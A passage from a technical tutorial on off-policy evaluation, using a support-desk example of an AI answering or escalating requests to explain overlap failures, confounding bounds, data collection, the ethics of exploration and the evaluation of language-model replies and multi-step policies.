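If the desk has previously changed its escalation rule, the analyst can use the log from before the change to estimate the new rule's harm rate, then compare the estimate with the rate observed afterward. This tests the whole procedure, including the covariates, the weights and the assumption that the log recorded everything important.

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) provides public data for such tests from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. Two recommendation policies ran during the same randomised trial, so researchers can use one policy's log to predict the other's result. Running them at the same time also avoids the risk, present in before-and-after comparisons, that traffic changed along with the policy.

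A replay at the desk would be imprecise. If the standard errors were 0.38 points for the prediction, as in the current estimate, and 0.16 points for the observed harm rate, only a gap of more than about 0.8 points would be distinguishable from chance. A successful replay of a small change also provides little evidence about a policy that escalates thirteen times as many requests.

The largest replay of this kind had discouraging results. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) took 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook and tried to recover their results without using the control groups. It compared users who saw an ad with eligible users who did not, using deep learning models to adjust for more than 5,000 user features. It measured lift, the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome.

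| Type of outcome | Median lift, experiment | Debiased machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as a page view | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. An auction decided who saw each ad, and Facebook did not keep the details of each auction for later analysis. They did not test balancing weights, but balancing the same 5,000 features could not have restored the missing information. A support desk can take the equivalent precaution by saving every input the escalation rule or the agent used, with the value it had at the time of the decision.

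## What to do when balance cannot be reached

Suppose the desk's staff reread the 500 high-risk requests and find that 100 of them were emergencies, such as a thief emptying a customer's account. The AI answered all 100, and 40 ended in harm. None of the 25 high-risk requests that people handled were emergencies.

The target policy would escalate the emergencies, which would make up 3.3% of its 3,000 escalated requests, but none of the logged escalations are emergencies. No nonnegative weights can raise that share above zero, because a weighted average of zeros is zero. A solver required to match the share exactly will report that no solution exists, but one with a loose tolerance may return weights as usual. The gap is only 0.19 standard deviations, using the standard deviation among the target requests. That is below the common threshold of 0.2, so it would pass a balance check.

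The same gap was hidden in the earlier estimate of 1.35%, which applied the 8% harm rate to all 500 high-risk requests even though the log contains no emergencies handled by a person.

An analyst can instead treat the harm rate of escalated emergencies as unknown. The other 9,900 requests contribute 70 harms from the low-risk band, 25 from the medium-risk band and 32 from the 400 remaining high-risk requests. Between 0 and 100 of the emergencies would end in harm, so the policy value lies between

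$$\frac{127}{10{,}000}=1.27\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{127+100}{10{,}000}=2.27\%.$$

Even the upper end is below the logged 2.63%, but each end has a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points. The true value can't be near both ends, so a 95% interval extends 1.645 standard errors beyond each end, not the usual 1.96. This interval runs from 0.7% to 2.8%, which includes the logged rate, so we can no longer conclude from the log that there is an improvement. The gamma method, which is more reliable with so few harms, gives an upper limit of 3.3%.

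### Changing the population or the policy

Trimming removes the cases that lack overlap. Without the emergencies, the target policy's estimated harm rate is 1.28%. This estimate covers 9,900 of the 10,000 requests, so the analyst has to compare it with the logged rate for the same requests, which is 2.25%. Comparing it with 2.63%, the logged rate for all 10,000, would make the new policy look better partly because the emergencies were excluded.

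A popular rule of thumb, from Crump, Hotz, Imbens and Mitnik (2009), drops every case whose propensity is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The desk never escalated more than 6.25% of any kind of request, so this rule would discard the whole log.

Overlap weights, which Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky proposed in 2018, avoid a cutoff. Each record gets a weight equal to the probability of the action it did not receive. A kind of request with escalation probability $e$ then counts in proportion to $e(1-e)$, which is zero for emergencies and largest where the two actions were equally likely. At the desk, the weighted population is 45% low-risk, 44% medium-risk and 11% high-risk. Escalation lowers harm by 2.5 points in that population, but the target policy would never escalate its low-risk requests. The weights emphasize the requests for which the logging policy was least predictable, which are of no particular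 interest to the desk.

Another option is to change the policy. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) compares three ways to learn a policy from a log that lacks some actions. One forbids those actions, another predicts their outcomes, and the third considers only policies that rarely use them. Suppose the desk's new policy made all its planned escalations except the emergencies, which the AI would answer. The log shows what happens when the AI answers emergencies, so this policy's harm rate can be estimated, at 1.67%. The normal 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 2.3% and excludes the logged rate. The gamma interval reaches 2.9%, so the evaluation still needs more logged escalations, but every part of this policy's value can in principle be estimated from such a log.

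Inverse-propensity weighting counts unsupported actions as having zero loss, so it can also lead to a bad choice when an algorithm learns a policy from the log. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a good policy has an expected loss of 0.1 and a bad one 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the bad policy makes 60% of its choices where the log has no records, a learning algorithm may select it even with unlimited data.

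A simple check is to average the inverse-propensity weights. If the propensities are correct, the expected average is 1 minus the share of the target policy's choices that the log can't support. At the desk, that is 0.99. But chance alone moves the average by about 0.026, which is more than the 0.01 gap the check needs to detect, so the log would have to be about 26 times as long for the check to reliably reveal the emergencies.

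Sachdeva and colleagues compared three approaches by learning policies from logs they had built from an image collection and a credit-card dataset. Forbidding unsupported actions worked poorly, probably because it often excluded the best action. Predicting the missing outcomes worked well until they withheld input features from the regression. They recommend limiting how often a policy can use unsupported actions, which worked well throughout and needed no outcome model.

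### Extrapolating to the emergencies

Some solvers allow negative weights, but these don't help if the analyst weights only the escalations, because no escalation was an emergency. For the same reason, a regression fitted to the escalations can't estimate a coefficient for emergencies. If the desk had recorded urgency as a number, the analyst could use negative weights to extrapolate linearly beyond the most urgent escalation to the emergencies.

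The AI's records offer another route. The AI answered 375 high-risk requests that were not emergencies, and 55 of them (14.7%) ended in harm. People had a rate of 8% on such requests, which is 6.7 points lower. A regression without an interaction assumes the same difference for emergencies and predicts

$$40\%+8\%-14.7\%=33.3\%.$$

The 375 ordinary requests that the AI answered have negative weights. If people instead reduce harm by the same proportion as they do for other high-risk requests, the prediction is 21.8%. The desk's overall rate is 1.60% under the first assumption and 1.49% under the second, and we can't tell from the log which is right. Both could be badly wrong, because if customers wait twenty minutes for a person, the thief may have finished by then, and the harm rate under escalation could exceed the AI's 40%.

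### Limiting how fast harm can change

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace a single prediction with a range. Their analyst assumes that the expected outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between cases. For an unsupported case $x$, the lowest and highest possible values are then

$$\max_j\big[\hat m(X_j)-L\,d(x,X_j)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_j\big[\hat m(X_j)+L\,d(x,X_j)\big],$$

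where $j$ runs over the supported cases, $d$ is the distance and $\hat m$ is an outcome model fitted where the log has records. The analyst also keeps the values within the outcome's natural limits. Unsupported cases never tighten each other's bounds, so the computer only has to compare each one with the supported cases.

Suppose the desk had scored urgency from 0 to 10, with emergencies at 10, and the most urgent escalations scored 8 and had a harm rate of 8%. If the harm rate can change by at most 10 percentage points for each one-point change in urgency, between 0% and 28% of escalated emergencies would end in harm. The policy value would then lie between 1.27% and 1.55%.

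The result depends on $L$, and the data provide only a minimum for it, because harm may change faster among emergencies than anywhere in the log. Khan and colleagues therefore advise starting from the decision and working out how much smoothness it requires. For the upper limit on the desk's harm rate to stay below 2.63%, escalated emergencies must have a harm rate below about 80%, which allows 36 points per urgency step. This assumption looks mild, but with the gamma method the rate must be below 34%, which is lower than the AI's own 40%. The three recorded harms affect this answer more than the choice of $L$ does.

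Another assumption in the same framework is that harm after escalation never falls as risk rises. Under this assumption, escalated emergencies have a harm rate of at least 8%, and the range is 1.35% to 2.27%. The original estimate is the most favourable value in that range.

| Response | What it changes or assumes | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave emergencies out | Covers 9,900 requests (logged rate 2.25%) | 1.28% |
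| Keep emergencies with the AI | Evaluates a different policy | 1.67% |
| Extrapolate from the AI's records | People help equally, in points or in proportion | 1.60% or 1.49% |
| Outcome limits | Nothing about escalated emergencies | 1.27% to 2.27% |
| Smoothness | At most 10 points of harm per urgency step | 1.27% to 1.55% |
| Monotonicity | Emergencies are at least as harmful as other high-risk requests | 1.35% to 2.27% |

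Khan and colleagues tested the smoothness bounds on an hour of traffic from Yahoo's front page, where the original system had chosen news articles at random. They treated the logs as if the system had shown some users only the more promising articles, and then evaluated policies that randomised for more users. Between 4% and 17% of the cases lacked overlap. With $L=1$, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than bounds from outcome limits alone. A regression without bounds overestimated the policies' click rates, most where it had to extrapolate furthest. The method works less well with many covariates, because most cases are then far from any supported one. It also lacks a standard confidence interval, because the bounds depend on the outcome model's estimates at particular points, and these converge slowly.

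### A deterministic rule in a Wisconsin court

When the logging policy is deterministic, every case lacks overlap, not just one small group as at the desk. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied such a rule in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person can go home on a signature or has to post cash bail. The judges receive a risk assessment, one part of which adds up points for a current violent offence, pending charges and earlier convictions, and flags anyone with four or more as likely to commit a new violent crime. No record shows how a case with three points turns out with a flag, or one with five points without it.

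The researchers had data from a trial that randomised only whether the judge saw the assessment. The judge saw it in 948 of 1,891 first-arrest cases. A new violent crime followed in 109 cases. At each point total, comparing cases with and without the assessment estimates the effect of showing the judge the existing flag or the absence of one, but not the effect of showing the opposite recommendation.

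The method bounds the missing effects and then chooses the rule with the best worst case. The existing rule needs no extrapolation, so its worst case equals its actual value. The method therefore departs from the existing rule only when the alternative would be at least as good under every effect that the assumptions allow.

To choose a new threshold, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that effects change smoothly with the point total. They allowed an effect to change from one total to the next by up to three times the largest jump between neighbouring estimates, and they used 80% confidence bands. The effect of showing no flag hardly varied with the total, so they could extrapolate it to people with more points. The effect of showing a flag jumped between five and six points, so the data placed essentially no limit on what a flag would do for people with fewer than four points.

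The result depended on how bad a violent crime was rated relative to a flag, which can lead to detention. If a crime was rated between 1 and 11 times as bad, the method raised the threshold from four points to six and removed 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the existing rule. When the method could change the points for each risk factor instead of the threshold, it kept the original points if a crime was rated at least five times as bad as a flag.

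Other parts of the analysis produced no change. When the researchers penalized the judge's use of cash bail instead of the flag, no new rule was safely better at any meaningful level of confidence. The bail recommendation combines two other scores, and there was little evidence for changing it. Cash bail had been recommended in only three cases with a score of 3 on one scale and two cases with a score of 2 on the other.

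The guarantee holds only if the true effects are as smooth as the researchers assumed, and the factor of three is a rule of thumb. When the cost ratio is above 11, the method keeps the old threshold because the evidence is weak, so this result doesn't show that the old threshold is better. Keeping it by default harms people who are jailed because of a needless flag.

### Bounds for hidden confounding

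An analyst can't balance a factor that nobody recorded. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a factor would have to be to change the conclusion. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), by Kallus and Zhou, applies this idea to choosing policies. Let $u$ be the hidden factor. Their model assumes that knowing $u$ changes the odds of the logged action by at most a factor of $\Gamma$:

$$\frac1\Gamma\ \le\ \frac{\pi_0(a\mid x,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_0(a\mid x,u)\big)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)}\ \le\ \Gamma.$$

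For a deterministic target policy, each correct weight then lies between

$$1+\frac1\Gamma\Big(\frac1{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-1\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\Gamma\Big(\frac1{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-1\Big).$$

With $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden confounding and each record keeps its usual weight. With $\Gamma=2$, a high-risk escalation at the desk could have any weight from 10.5 to 39 instead of 20. To find the highest possible harm rate, the analyst gives the harmful records their largest weights and lowers the others so that the total stays the same. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives this set of weights and notes that Kallus and Zhou find the worst case with a one-dimensional search.

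Excluding the emergencies, the desk's weighted harms can be as high as $72+63\Gamma$. This is 135 when $\Gamma=1$, as before, and 198 when $\Gamma=2$, or 1.98% of requests. The improvement disappears when $\Gamma$ reaches about 3. If the analyst also allows for sampling error with the normal approximation, it disappears when $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.4.

The true $\Gamma$ cannot be calculated from the log, but recorded covariates indicate how large it might be. If the desk had not recorded the risk band, the band would have been a hidden factor with a $\Gamma$ of 2.3. At the desk where agents avoided angry customers, people took 1% of the angry high-risk requests and 9% of the calm ones, compared with 5% overall, so $\Gamma$ was 5.2. It is easy to imagine a second factor as influential as the risk band, and if one existed, the desk's evidence would no longer support its conclusion.

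Kallus and Zhou use the bounds to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a baseline, which may be the current policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a closely related criterion, the worst-case gain over a baseline. Comparing a policy with a baseline is easier than estimating the policy's value by itself, because cases where both would act alike cancel out.

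### Balancing with proxies

Sometimes the log contains traces of the hidden factor. Nobody at the desk recorded anger, but capital letters, exclamation marks and past complaints can be signs of it. Adding these proxies to the balancing list reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Two customers can write in the same style when only one is angry, and agents who talk to them may notice the difference.

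*Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance* (Bennett and Kallus, 2019) balances the hidden factor itself. The method needs a model of the factor's distribution given the proxies and the logged action, which also carries information about the factor. At the desk where agents avoided angry customers, for example, 10% of the escalated high-risk requests came from angry people, compared with 52% of those left to the AI. The analyst draws several plausible values of the hidden factor for each record from the model, averages the kernel similarities between records over those draws, and solves a quadratic program much like the one Kallus uses for recorded covariates.

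Inverse-propensity weights are unbiased for every outcome function when there is no hidden confounding, but Bennett and Kallus prove that no single set of weights has this property when the confounders are hidden and the log contains only proxies for them. Their weights limit the worst error over a chosen class of outcome functions, and the estimate still converges to the new policy's true value as the log grows.

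The theorem requires overlap at every level of the hidden factor, so it does not apply if agents refused all angry customers. It also assumes that the model of the hidden factor is known, and the experiments use the correct model. At the desk, learning that model from writing style alone might be harder than recording whether the customer was angry, so the method is most useful for old logs, where it is too late to record this.

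### Collecting the missing records

A worst-case rule would leave the emergencies with the AI forever, because the AI causes harm in 40% of them and escalation might cause harm in all of them. A desk that never escalates an emergency collects no data on how escalation turns out, so it needs to collect new data.

This example excludes emergencies. If the desk escalates a random half of the medium- and high-risk requests among its next 2,000, it adds about 250 medium-risk and 50 high-risk escalations to the original 100 and 25. The standard error then falls from 0.38 to about 0.22 points. Another 2,000 requests under the old policy would lower it only to 0.35.

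Randomisation also removes the hidden confounding in the new records, provided nobody overrides the random assignments. If the analyst distrusts the old escalations and discards them, the standard error is still 0.26 points. Escalations rise from 2% of traffic to 15%, halfway to the level required for the target policy. If the new escalations have worse outcomes than the old ones, the added workload may be one reason.

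Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, work out which actions the new data should contain. They weight every record by the average of the two logging policies, in proportion to the number of records from each. A medium-risk escalation's weight then falls from 25 to 8.6. The combined estimate is unbiased even where the old log had no overlap, as long as the new policy covers the gap. If new records make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, the best probabilities $q(a)$ for a case with covariates $x$ minimise

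$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2\,\mathbb E[Y^2\mid x,a]}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)+\alpha\,q(a)}.$$

For a deterministic target policy, only one term in this sum is nonzero, so the best plan is to run the target policy. Escalating all the new medium- and high-risk requests would lower the desk's standard error to 0.18 points, but it would leave no AI-answered ones from the same weeks for comparison, which is a good reason to escalate only half.

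When the target policy randomises, the formula can assign more requests to the more harmful action because that action's outcomes vary more. Suppose the target policy would escalate half of the medium-risk requests and the desk had no old log. The AI's harm rate on these requests is 4% and people's is 1%, so the plan with the lowest variance has the AI answer twice as many as people do. But the desk's actual log already has so many AI answers that the lowest-variance plan would escalate every new medium-risk request.

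A team that can't design a new policy can sometimes collect more data under existing ones. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) gives an algorithm for spending a fixed budget across several existing policies, each with its own cost per record. After each purchase, the algorithm updates its estimates and finds the target policy with the largest remaining variance. It then buys from the existing policy whose records reduce that variance most per unit of cost. Overlap has to hold only for the combined data. If one of the desk's teams already escalated half of the medium- and high-risk requests, a record from that team would be worth buying at up to about eleven times the cost of a record under the old policy.

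If the log already covers most actions well, a team can limit live exploration to the missing actions, as in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). At the desk, that would mean experimenting only with the emergencies, which are 1% of the traffic. When the missing action is a language model's reply, a team may be able to run the model on old requests without exposing any customers to the new replies.

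### When to run a live test

Malmir and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when a log is good enough to choose between candidate policies. They train a classifier to distinguish logged cases from those each candidate would produce, and measure the share of a candidate's cases that look very unlike the log. With unlimited data and outcomes between 0 and 1, the loss from choosing the wrong candidate is at most twice the largest such share. If the company can't tolerate a loss that large, it tests the candidates live.

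For the desk, emergencies alone bring the share to 1%, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2 points. This is more than the apparent 1.3-point difference between the two policies, so the rule calls for a live test.

The rule is very cautious. In Malmir and colleagues' simulations, the average share was about 12% even where overlap was best, which guarantees only that the loss is below 24 points. The actual average loss there was at most 0.3 points for every estimator. A company that followed the guarantee literally would test almost everything. In production, their reason for a live test was instead that the best two of five candidates differed by an estimated 0.15%, and the order of those two reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples.

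A live test can also waste data. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when both policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about the difference between them. The usual analysis subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's. Jeunen subtracts a constant from the outcomes and weights each record by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of taking its action, divided by the action's overall probability in the test. The variance of this estimate is never higher than that of the usual one.

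At the desk, the two policies treat nearly all low-risk requests alike. With half of the traffic under each policy, Jeunen's estimator would have 39% less variance, so the desk would need about 2,300 requests instead of 3,700 for an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference of 1.28 points. Jeunen also shows that an even split of traffic doesn't always give the most precise estimate.

### Who bears the harm of exploration

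Khan and colleagues warn that choosing actions uniformly at random can be ethically or financially prohibitive when some actions are undesirable. Sachdeva and colleagues note that logging policies tend to avoid actions with poor outcomes, so the gaps in a log are often where exploration would do the most harm. Before randomising, the desk should ask why its rule kept emergencies away from people, because there may have been a good reason, such as the waiting time.

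The customers in an experiment take the risk, and later customers get most of the benefit. This is easy to justify for ordinary requests. In every thousand requests, the 250 medium-risk and 50 high-risk ones chosen for escalation would lead to about 20 harms if the AI handled them, while the log suggests 6 or 7 if people did. If that estimate is right, keeping the old policy also harms customers, with about 13 more harms per thousand requests than the new one.

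The emergencies are harder. About 20 would arrive among the 2,000 new requests, and randomising them would send 10 to a person. The AI would have harmed about 4 of those 10 customers, while people might harm anywhere from none to all of them. If people harmed three, the exact 95% interval for their harm rate would be 7% to 65%, so the rate would still be very uncertain after the experiment.

The desk could reduce the risk by having the AI freeze the account immediately before it escalates the request, but that is a new action, so the results would apply only to a policy that also freezes accounts. The desk could also escalate emergencies one at a time and stop after a set number of harms. Designs that only minimise variance do not account for harm. Biswas and Zhu's method accepts a cost for each record, which a desk could base on expected harm instead of money, but nobody knows the expected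 harm for escalated emergencies.

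## When the action is a text or a sequence of steps

So far, the desk's policies have chosen between two actions. Suppose the desk now keeps its escalation rule but replaces the language model that writes the AI's replies. The action is then the whole reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a reply is a product of token probabilities. The inverse-propensity weight is therefore also a product:

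$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}.$$

Small differences between the models compound quickly. Suppose each token is a choice between two plausible options. The old model picks each option half of the time, and the new model picks the first 60% of the time. Each factor in the product is then 1.2 or 0.8, with a mean square of 1.04, so the whole weight for a text of $T$ tokens has a mean square of $1.04^T$. The effective sample size is the number of records divided by that mean square.

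| Tokens in the reply | Mean square of the weight | Median weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 6,756 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0.13 | 198 |
| 200 | 2,551 | 0.017 | 4 |

Overlap holds in this example, because both models could have written every reply, but it is extremely weak. An effective sample size calculated from a real log would look better than 4, because about half of the mean square at 200 tokens comes from replies that the old model writes less than one time in ten million, and the log almost certainly contains none of them.

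The length of the reply doesn't matter if the new policy only changes which model writes it. Suppose a router picks model $a$, which then writes text $y$ with probability $p_a(y\mid x)$. The text's probability appears in both policies and cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,p_a(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,p_a(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

If the old router gave each of four models at least a 10% chance, no weight exceeds 10. The same is true of a single choice among tools, if the tools themselves stay the same. With repeated choices, the weight is again a product of the ratios from each step. If an agent picked one of four tools uniformly at random at each of ten steps, a deterministic target policy would match all ten choices in about one log in a million.

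### Even weights that barely reweight

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested weighting on whole replies in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and had five language-model configurations answer all of them. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, a larger model, and a configuration told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 graded every answer, and they treated its grades as the true outcomes.

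The raw weights were almost useless, so the researchers had a cheap judge model score each logged response and replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depend on that score. In the table, "typical region" means the responses that are about as predictable under the new configuration as 90% of its own responses.

| New configuration | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Logged responses in its typical region |
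|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Changed prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

With the stabilised weights, the estimates ranked 47% of configuration pairs correctly, about what chance would give. Scoring fresh responses with a calibrated judge ranked 94% correctly.

The high effective sample sizes help explain the failure. When the effective sample size is 95.4%, the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22 around their average of 1. An average using these weights can't differ from the plain average of the log by more than 0.22 standard deviations of the outcome. The estimates for very different configurations therefore stay close to the logging policy's score.

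The error figures fit this explanation. Excluding the unhelpful configuration, the typical error was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for fresh responses. The remaining configurations seem to have had similar true scores, so an estimate near the logged average was close for all of them but didn't show which was better. The estimates also often failed to identify the unhelpful configuration. A method that always ranked that configuration last and guessed the order of the others would have ranked 70% of pairs correctly.

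### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure differently, with a lower limit on the standard error. Take any region of prompts and responses that contains a share $\alpha$ of the new policy's responses and a share $\beta$ of the logged ones. Then

$$\text{standard error}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome noise in the region. The log has about $\beta n$ records there, and they have to carry a share $\alpha$ of the total weight. If they carry it equally, their noise contributes at least $\sigma\alpha/\sqrt{\beta n}$. The last factor measures how unequal the correct weights are within the region.

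For the desk's original escalations, $\alpha$ is 30% and $\beta$ is 1.25%. With the noise of the medium-risk band, the bound is 0.27 percentage points, and the actual standard error is about 0.38.

For the changed prompt, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.494, so incomplete coverage raises the limit by only about 35% compared with a log from the new policy itself. But Landesberg and Narayan report a factor of 60.5 for this configuration, so most of it must come from unequal weights inside the region. The larger model had much worse coverage (19.0%) but a smaller factor (23.8). Multiplying hundreds of token ratios explains these numbers better than a shortage of logged responses in the region does.

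Unreliable token probabilities made the weights even more unequal. To calculate a weight, the researchers fed each logged response through the new configuration and read off the probability of every token. When the new configuration was the same model with a new seed, every weight should have been 1 and the raw effective sample size 100%, but it was 26.2%. In a 400-token response, independent errors of about 6% per token would be enough to cause this drop. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the errors to rounding and to the hosting service's non-deterministic output, and say they can't separate this problem from poor coverage.

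None of this tests balancing weights, because the stabilised weights did not balance any covariates. The term $\sigma\alpha/\sqrt{\beta n}$ in the bound still limits balancing weights, as it does any weights that give the region its proper share. The factor for unequal weights does not carry over, because balancing weights only have to match the features that affect the outcome, such as whether a reply promises a refund or quotes the correct rule. An analyst who could list those features could balance them without token probabilities, but would need a sample of the new model's replies to compute the target averages.

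### Generating the new replies

An analyst who can run the new model on old requests may not need weights. In Landesberg and Narayan's preferred method, each configuration answers the prompts, and the cheap judge scores the answers. The researchers collect the expensive grade for a small random sample of the logging policy's answers. They use that sample to learn how to predict the grade from the judge score and response length, then average the predicted grades for each configuration.

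This method ranked 99% of pairs correctly with expensive grades for only 5% of the prompts, at about a fourteenth of the cost of grading everything. The 94% is the average over all sample sizes and grading budgets. Most of the advantage over weighting comes from the fresh responses, since even the uncalibrated judge ranked 91% of pairs correctly. Calibration mattered more for the scores themselves, because without it the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Adding a weighted correction from the log, as in a doubly robust estimator, did not improve the rankings.

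Generating fresh responses removes the need for overlap, but the calibrated judge's errors must average zero on the new configuration's responses. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this with 50 to 200 expensive grades for each new configuration. The unhelpful configuration failed the check because the calibrated judge overrated its answers by 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The method also requires a person or model that can recognise the outcome from the text. An expert can see that a new reply gives wrong advice about a refund, but can't tell whether the customer would have acted on it. To measure harms that depend on what the customer does, the analyst still needs outcomes from real conversations.

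### Replacing overlap with similarity

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) combines new replies with weighted logged replies. It turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks for nonnegative weights that make the logged embeddings resemble the new ones. Resemblance is measured by how far one set of points would have to move to match the other.

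The simplest version assigns each new reply to the nearest logged reply, then weights each logged reply by the fraction of new replies assigned to it. The published method smooths these assignments to make them easier to compute. It then corrects a judge's average score for the new replies, using the judge's weighted errors on logged replies that people have graded.

These are balancing weights with embeddings as the covariates. If a function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its imbalance is at most $L$ times the average distance moved. The method therefore requires that the judge's error vary smoothly with the embedding and that the new replies have embeddings near those of logged replies. This overlap is far easier to get than overlap between exact token sequences. But smoothness is a risky assumption for a support desk, because "You can claim a refund" and "You can't claim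 a refund" may have similar embeddings, and a judge could be right about one and wrong about the other.

With GPT-4 as the target on Chatbot Arena data, Xiang and colleagues' method estimated the win rate with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.414 for importance weighting and 0.088 for a doubly robust estimator. The competing methods had to estimate their ratios with a classifier because token probabilities were unavailable, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done with exact ratios. In Xiang and colleagues' theory, one term in the error shrinks slowly when the embeddings vary in many directions. Halving that term takes about 32 times as many graded replies if the embeddings vary in five directions, and about 1,000 times as many if they vary in ten.

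Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid token probabilities by using what they know about the target policy. Their new policy has the logging model write $N$ replies and sends the one with the highest score from an automatic scorer. If a share $F$ of the model's replies to the same prompt would score lower than the logged reply, and ties are negligible, the correct weight is

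$$w=N\,F^{N-1}.$$

With $N=4$, a reply with a median score has a weight of 0.5 and the best possible reply has a weight of 4. No weight can exceed $N$, however long the reply is. The analyst estimates $F$ by drawing more replies from the logging model and scoring them. The effective sample size is about 44% of the log with $N=4$. It falls to 2% with $N=100$, because the new policy then mostly sends replies that the old one rarely wrote. The formula doesn't apply if the desk switches to a different model.

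### Balancing over several steps

A conversation with several steps raises a further problem, because the covariates at later steps partly result from earlier actions. Suppose the desk's AI can ask a clarifying question before it either answers or escalates. The logs contain 1,000 conversations that began alike, and the AI asked a question in 200 of them, chosen at random.

| First step | Request then clear | Request then unclear |
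|---|---|---|
| AI asked a question | 150 | 50 |
| AI did not ask | 400 | 400 |

The AI then escalated a random 10% of the requests in each cell. The target policy would always ask, then answer the clear requests and escalate the unclear ones.

Balancing the second step towards the logged mix of 550 clear and 450 unclear requests would be wrong, because 750 would be clear and 250 unclear under the target policy. Inverse-propensity weighting gets this mix right, but only five conversations include both a question and the escalation of an unclear request, and each has a weight of 50.

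Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, choose the weights one step at a time. Every record starts with a weight of 1. At step $h$, the new weights $w_h$ have to satisfy, as closely as possible,

$$\frac1n\sum_iw_h^{(i)}f\big(s_h^{(i)},a_h^{(i)}\big)=\frac1n\sum_iw_{h-1}^{(i)}\sum_a\pi\big(a\mid s_h^{(i)}\big)f\big(s_h^{(i)},a\big)$$

for every function $f$ in a chosen class. Here $s_h$ is the state, meaning what the system knows about the case at that step, and $a_h$ is the action it took. The right-hand side takes the states reached under the previous weights and asks what the target policy would do in them. The left-hand side has to match this using actions in the log. If several sets of weights match equally well, the method can pick the one with the smallest mean square.

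At the desk, the first step gives a weight of 5 to the 200 conversations with a question and zero to the rest. This produces the target of 750 clear and 250 unclear requests for the second step. That step can use all 45 escalations of unclear requests, whether or not the AI asked a question first. Each gets a weight of 5.6, so the estimate no longer depends on only five conversations. This is a large gain, but it assumes that the harm from escalating an unclear request doesn't depend on whether the AI asked first. Requests that remain unclear after a question may well be harder, and the 40 escalations made without a question would then make escalation look too safe.

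At each step, Li and Jiang's error bound consists of the largest remaining imbalance over the chosen class and a noise term that grows with the root mean square of the weights and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. To see why matching is enough, let $Q(s,a)$ be the total outcome expected from state $s$ onwards if the system takes action $a$ now and follows the target policy afterwards. On average, the outcome at one step equals $Q$ at that step minus $Q$ at the next. When the weights match $Q$ from step to step, the intermediate $Q$ terms cancel, leaving only $Q$ at the start, which is the policy value.

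The main assumption is therefore that the class contains $Q$. Li and Jiang's bound does not require the weights to equal the true ratios, and it has no separate penalty for a large class. But a larger class is harder to match, so it can still increase the remaining imbalance or the weights. The weights at each step must also not depend on that step's outcome or on anything later, just as the weights for a single action should not depend on the harms.

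Some processes have no natural last step. Wang, Qi and Wong (2021), in *Projected State-action Balancing Weights for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handle these with one condition for all the records:

$$\frac1{nT}\sum_{i,t}\omega_{i,t}\Big[f(S_{i,t},A_{i,t})-\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid S_{i,t+1})f(S_{i,t+1},a)\Big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid S_0)f(S_0,a)\Big].$$

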